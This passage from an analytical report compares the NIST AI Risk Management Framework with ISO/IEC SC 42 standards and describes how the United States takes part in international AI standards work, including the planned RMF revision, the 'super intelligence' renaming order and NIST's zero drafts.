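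| Validity and reliability | 5.5.2.2, 5.5.2.3, 5.5.2.9 |
| Safety | None |
| Security and resilience | 5.5.2.4 |
| Accountability and transparency | 5.5.2.8 |
| Explainability and interpretability | 5.5.2.6 |
| Protection of privacy | None |
| Fairness and management of harmful bias | 5.5.2.10 |
| None | Controllability (5.5.2.7) |
| None | Predictability (5.5.2.7) |
| None | Dependability (5.5.2.1) |

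Controllability and predictability have the same clause number and 5.5.2.5 is missing, so one of the numbers may be a mistake.

INCITS gives two reasons for the gaps. First, ISO/IEC 5339 took most of its discussion from ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 24028, which NIST did not follow. Second, NIST treats the characteristics as socio-technical attributes, which depend on people and organisations as well as on the technology, while ISO/IEC 5339 treats them as non-functional characteristics of an application, which describe how well the software works rather than what it does.

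This explains the difference in tone better than it explains the empty cells. Both 22989 and TR 24028 include privacy and safety among their examples of trustworthiness, so a section derived from those documents could easily have covered them. Engineers also treat safety as a non-functional characteristic, as they do security, and INCITS did find a match for security.

Some of the gaps on the AI RMF side arise because NIST covers the same topic under a different heading. In 22989, controllability means that a person or another outside agent can intervene in a system's functioning. NIST has no characteristic of that name, but its passage on safety recommends the ability to shut down or modify a system, and MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. A company that worked only from the crosswalk would miss these links.

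SC 42 calls an AI system predictable when stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about its outputs. The closest term in the AI RMF is reliability, but a system can perform as required even when its users cannot anticipate a particular output.

### Conflicting definitions within SC 42

SC 42 has also had trouble reaching agreement internally. Jeon built the matrix for a WG 3 group planning future work, based on an idea from two of its experts, Harm Ellens and David Wotton. It covers 20 documents, including some from outside WG 3, and reflects their status in about 2022, when ISO/IEC 23894 was still a draft.

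Bias has three meanings in the matrix. TR 24028 (2020) defined it as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". A year later, TR 24027 used the more neutral "systematic difference in treatment", which 22989 adopted. TR 29119-11, a report on software testing, uses bias for the distance between a model's prediction and a desired fair one. A tester following TR 29119-11 would calculate that distance, whereas one following TR 24028 would look for favoured groups.

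Autonomy also has three definitions. In TR 24028, an autonomous system follows its own rules as a result of self-learning and is not subject to outside control. In TR 29119-11, it only has to work for sustained periods without human intervention. Under the much stricter definition in ISO/IEC 22989, it must be able to change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention. A warehouse robot that runs unattended for a month on fixed instructions is autonomous only under TR 29119-11. NIST's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which fits badly with ISO/IEC 22989, where a system is either autonomous or not.

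TR 24028 defined accountability as the ability to trace actions to whoever performed them. The newer definition, in 22989, is about responsibility and requires one person or body to answer to another. If an employer's computer logs show which manager approved each rejection, they meet the older definition, but they don't meet the newer one if the manager does not have to answer to anyone. NIST does not define accountability, but its concern with roles and redress is closer to the definition in 22989.

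SC 42 intended ISO/IEC 22989 to settle such conflicts by giving its other documents a common vocabulary. Jeon marks the TR 24028 definitions of all three terms as early working versions, now deprecated, and the 22989 definitions as current. There are signs that the common vocabulary worked. For example, the draft of TS 8200 took its definition of controllability from 22989.

However, safety, security and privacy are all marked as deprecated for TR 24028, and the matrix shows no replacement for them in 22989. All three terms are central to risk management. INCITS also found no match for safety or privacy in ISO/IEC 5339.

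### The revision of the AI RMF

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 policy actions. One is for NIST to revise the AI RMF and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, archived by AGORA, 2025).

Two of these three subjects are hard to find in the framework. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not occur in NIST's text of version 1.0. The third affects several passages:

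- GOVERN 3 gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks.
- GOVERN 3.1 recommends that a diverse team inform decisions, with demographics as one kind of diversity.
- MAP 1.2 asks for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.
- Section 2 and Appendix C recommend demographically diverse teams, and Appendix A includes diversity and inclusion experts among those who design AI systems.

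A broad reading of the instruction could cover more passages. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, and Appendix B lists the effect of computing on the environment among the risks of AI. Neither mentions climate change, so NIST could keep both. The instruction might also apply to the description of fairness in Section 3, which mentions "equality and equity".

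If NIST removed GOVERN 3, it would need to move GOVERN 3.2, which covers the roles of people who oversee AI systems and has nothing to do with workforce diversity. If NIST then renumbered the later categories, existing crosswalks would point to the wrong ones. Removing GOVERN 3 would otherwise have little effect on agreement with ISO/IEC, at least for impact assessment, because INCITS/AI found no match for it in ISO/IEC 42005.

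NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" among its upcoming work. In August, it repeated the White House's instruction in a notice on its website and described a revised version as in progress. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would be 2.0.

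### The "super intelligence" order

A second change is to the technology's name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), this applies to new correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory material. Existing statutes, regulations and other documents keep their wording unless amended.

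*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order renames artificial intelligence "SI" but keeps the existing definition in federal law. A simple program that recommends job applicants could therefore be SI, although technology companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended on 28 November, but Giella was still quoting the original definition on 6 December.

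NIST quickly changed the title of its AI topic page to *Super intelligence*, on 30 September, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the renamed centre and two security agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives advice on "SI agents" that take actions their operators did not tell them to take. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that used the new term for a workshop held in May, four months before the order.

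Document numbers are changing as well. NIST's guide to attacks on machine-learning systems used to belong to the NIST AI 100-2 series. The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), calls that series "historical", refers to "SI systems" and has the number SP 2400-102. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

The AI RMF has kept its name so far. The retitled topic page still listed it as the "AI Risk Management Framework", and the order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued. But the forthcoming revision will be a new publication, so NIST may give it a new title and, judging by the guide to attacks, a number outside the AI 100 series.

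Wiley Rein warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards and state law. SC 42 still uses the term "artificial intelligence", and California's governor has ordered state agencies to do the same. As long as SI and AI have the same legal meaning, this is mostly an inconvenience for users of the crosswalks. If Congress adopts a different definition of SI, users will also have to check whether a NIST document and an ISO/IEC standard still cover the same systems.

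## How the United States takes part in the ISO/IEC committee

The American vote in SC 42 belongs to ANSI, a private non-profit organisation, rather than to NIST, which publishes the AI RMF. In January 2018, when ANSI called for American experts to join the new subcommittee, it described itself as the US member of ISO and, through the US National Committee, of the IEC.

ANSI relies on technical advisory groups to work out American positions, and other organisations run most of these groups. ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities*, dated 14 October 2025, names the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) as responsible for JTC 1 and for 15 of the 17 subcommittees listed under it, including SC 42.

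INCITS/AI, the U.S. group for SC 42, dates from 2018. Its main job is to prepare American comments and votes on SC 42's drafts. It has also written several of the crosswalks that NIST publishes.

### From a comment to a vote

If an engineer at an American software company finds that a test in a WG 3 draft on assessing the reliability of AI systems would give a different result each time, she can raise the problem in INCITS/AI, provided her company is a member. In a recruitment notice from about late 2020, INCITS described monthly online meetings and standing ad hoc groups for technical discussion. Members could just follow the work or comment on drafts.

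If the other members of INCITS/AI accept the engineer's objection, it goes to SC 42 as an American comment. She may be able to defend it herself, since all members are eligible to attend SC 42's international meetings. The WG 3 experts then discuss it alongside comments from other countries and decide whether to change the text. They do not hold a national ballot at this point, so a persuasive comment from one country can lead to a change.

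Countries vote when a project moves from one stage to the next. The first ballot is on whether to start the project. Later ballots can cover the committee draft, the DIS and the FDIS. Each national body has one vote, however many experts it sends. The ballot on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. By that stage it is too late for the engineer to propose a better test, because countries can only accept or reject the text.

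INCITS/AI has to settle the American position before each ballot. INCITS may use a different threshold, but in another US advisory group, AAMI, a standards organisation for medical devices, requires two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. Under that rule, if 24 members voted, nine could block a position.

The United States has one vote among the committee's 49 full members, and it could not stop the reliability proposal in October 2024. But a country that fails to stop a proposal can still influence the text. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of webinar slides from March, lists reliability assessment (project 25570), apparently the same work, among the agency's contributions to WG 3.

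### Who belongs to INCITS/AI

INCITS recruits from American industry, government and universities. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of participants as of April 2024, has 42 entries, most of them companies. They include technology suppliers such as Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, and organisations better known as users of technology, such as Visa and the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente. Foreign-owned companies can also take part, and the list includes Nokia, Philips and Futurewei, a US subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei.

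The list has five federal bodies: NIST, the National Security Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, and the departments of State and Homeland Security. It also has two universities, George Mason and San Jose State. The only clear example of a civil society group is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on threats to human survival. The Consumer Technology Association, also on the list, is a trade association for technology companies rather than a civil society group.

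As of November 2025, all four officers of INCITS's AI committee came from companies. Rohit Israni of CertientAI was chair, Lenora Zimmerman of Google was vice-chair, Michael Thieme of Accenture was secretary, and John Calhoon of Microsoft was international representative. Google was not on the April 2024 membership list, so the membership has probably changed since then.

### The secretariat and the chair

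The United States also has two administrative roles in SC 42, but they don't give it control of the committee's standards. ANSI runs the secretariat, with Heather Benko as secretary, according to ANSI's undated page *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. The secretariat handles documents, meetings and ballots. The chair, Wael William Diab, leads the meetings and judges whether members have reached consensus. That judgement can matter in a close dispute, but ISO expects chairs to set national interests aside, and neither role brings an extra vote.

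A chair's nationality also does not reliably indicate their employer. When SC 42 was starting in January 2018, Diab was a senior director at Huawei.

The working groups draft the standards, and WG 3's convenor and secretary are both from Ireland's delegation. ANSI's publicity can blur the distinction between drafting a standard and running a secretariat. *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) announced the publication of ISO/IEC 42001. Its full title credits the United States with leading the standard's development, and the article points to the country's "leading role" in JTC 1, where ANSI also runs the secretariat. A well-run secretariat helps a standard reach publication, but it is little evidence of which country's ideas are in the text.

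### NIST's part in international standards

NIST is one of many participants in INCITS/AI. It also coordinates federal agencies' involvement in AI standards through an interagency working group. It collects opinions from companies and other interested groups, forms its own view and presents it in standards bodies.

The March 2026 slides list NIST contributions to 15 projects or series, nearly all in SC 42. Besides reliability, NIST experts work with WG 3 on the quality of AI systems (25058) and the risks of generative AI (25568). In WG 1, NIST provides the editor for a common data format for reporting AI incidents (25870). An editor prepares the drafts, and so has more influence over the wording than someone who only comments.

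NIST also advises against standardising some subjects too early. It considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready, but says explainability needs "significant foundational work" first. WG 3 had published TS 6254, on explainability, only six months earlier. TS 6254 is a technical specification rather than a full standard, which makes the disagreement smaller. NIST is prepared to oppose projects as well as contribute to them, and in its slides it invites the audience to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work".

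### The zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards. A zero draft is a detailed text that NIST prepares with public comments and then submits to a standards body as a proposal. NIST says it started the project because AI standards are needed quickly and require many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack. People can comment by email without joining a committee.

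NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered. The first is documentation of AI models and datasets. NIST's *Extended Outline*, published in September 2025, was about transparency "between AI stakeholders". The full draft of July 2026 focuses on documentation for the public. It includes templates with recommended and optional fields for developers to fill in. For example, the supplier of a hiring tool might use one to describe the data used to build its model.

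Comments on this draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST has said the next revision may be the last. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that NIST may still use late comments when it contributes to the formal standards process.

The second topic, testing and evaluation of AI systems, was still at the outline stage at the end of July. The planned draft will give organisations a general approach to testing and will not cover specific methods. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a newer version of either document or submitted one to a standards body.

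It is too soon to say whether zero drafts save time. NIST took 16 months from the announcement to produce its first full draft, and the formal process has not begun. Starting with a complete text should shorten the early drafting, but countries must still vote on it, and NIST expects it to change. SC 42 already has a transparency standard, ISO/IEC 12792. NIST adjusted its topics to reduce overlap with existing projects, but it would still have to persuade other countries that they need another document.

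The wording may cause a smaller problem, because the next revision will come after the "super intelligence" order. Giella reported in December that some agencies were still using "AI", so NIST's choice is hard to predict. If NIST uses the new term, SC 42 would probably have to change it back to "AI".

### American editions of ISO/IEC standards

Even if the United States votes for an ISO/IEC standard, INCITS has to adopt the text separately before it becomes an American National Standard. INCITS has adopted SC 42's main documents without changing their content. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. The American edition, INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024), is numbered INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024). A reseller's entry for the same edition, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2024), dates it to 29 July 2024, about seven months after the international version.

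INCITS also adopted ISO/IEC 23894 without changes in *Information technology* (2023), the same year the original was published. It adopted ISO/IEC 42005, the guide to impact assessment, in *Information technology* (2025). Adoption gives a document national status, but its use remains voluntary.

### Openness, cost and the weight of industry

The main argument for the American system is that the people who build and use AI know which rules are practical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports industry-led consensus standards for this reason. In its comments on NIST's outline for testing, the Chamber praised the zero drafts and argued that voluntary standards are flexible enough to keep up with rapid change.

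Many kinds of organisation can take part, but doing so is expensive, and even NIST pays for membership. In June 2026, NIST gave notice that it intended to buy a one-year INCITS membership, including a seat on the Executive Board, according to Govly's *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, runs INCITS and sells the membership.

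Time is probably a bigger obstacle than the fee. In mid-2024, WG 3 was meeting online six or seven times a month, in addition to any INCITS/AI meetings. A large company can make this part of someone's job, but a small charity would struggle to follow even one project. The finished standards also cost money. The reseller charges €285.94 before tax for the 64-page American edition of ISO/IEC 42001, while the AI RMF is free.

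Companies that buy AI and companies that supply it both sit on INCITS/AI, and they want different things. A hospital group that buys AI, for example, has good reason to ask for more documentation than a supplier would like to provide. But buyers are a poor substitute for the people a system affects. The April 2024 list includes HireLogic, which makes software for job interviews, but no organisation that speaks mainly for job applicants.

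Civil society groups can also take part at the international level, through liaison with SC 42. An undated ISO list includes 25 outside organisations in category A, the closest form of liaison, among them Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the Partnership on AI. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has a lower category of liaison, which lets it take part in working groups. Liaison organisations can contribute to the discussion but cannot vote, and they face the same demands on their time.

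Zero drafts help with the first part of this problem because a consumer group can send NIST one email and have its point considered. After NIST submits the draft, the group would need to join a committee or find an ally on one to defend that point.

### The AI Action Plan and American influence

The White House is more concerned about foreign influence. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, in the copy archived by AGORA, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. There, the White House objects to burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and attempts by Chinese companies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The section names the United Nations, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, among others, but not ISO or IEC.

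The plan recommends that the departments of State and Commerce use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also calls for exporting American standards along with American hardware, models and software.

The federal government has limited means of influencing SC 42. Federal bodies made up 5 of the 42 participants in INCITS/AI in April 2024, too few to adopt a position alone or to block one under a two-thirds rule with everyone voting. Their influence depends mostly on supplying experts, editors and good drafts.

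In slides from 27 March 2026, NIST presents the zero drafts as a response to the plan's recommendation on standards bodies. But the project is four months older than the plan, and its original aims were speed and wider participation. ANSI has given the project some support by including it among new ways to speed up standards work at a session of its 2026 Innovation Summit.

The zero drafts may serve the plan's purpose best if they do not look like American policy. SC 42 includes China and many European countries, whose votes count as much as the American one. These countries have more reason to accept a useful template for documenting datasets than a text written to promote American values.
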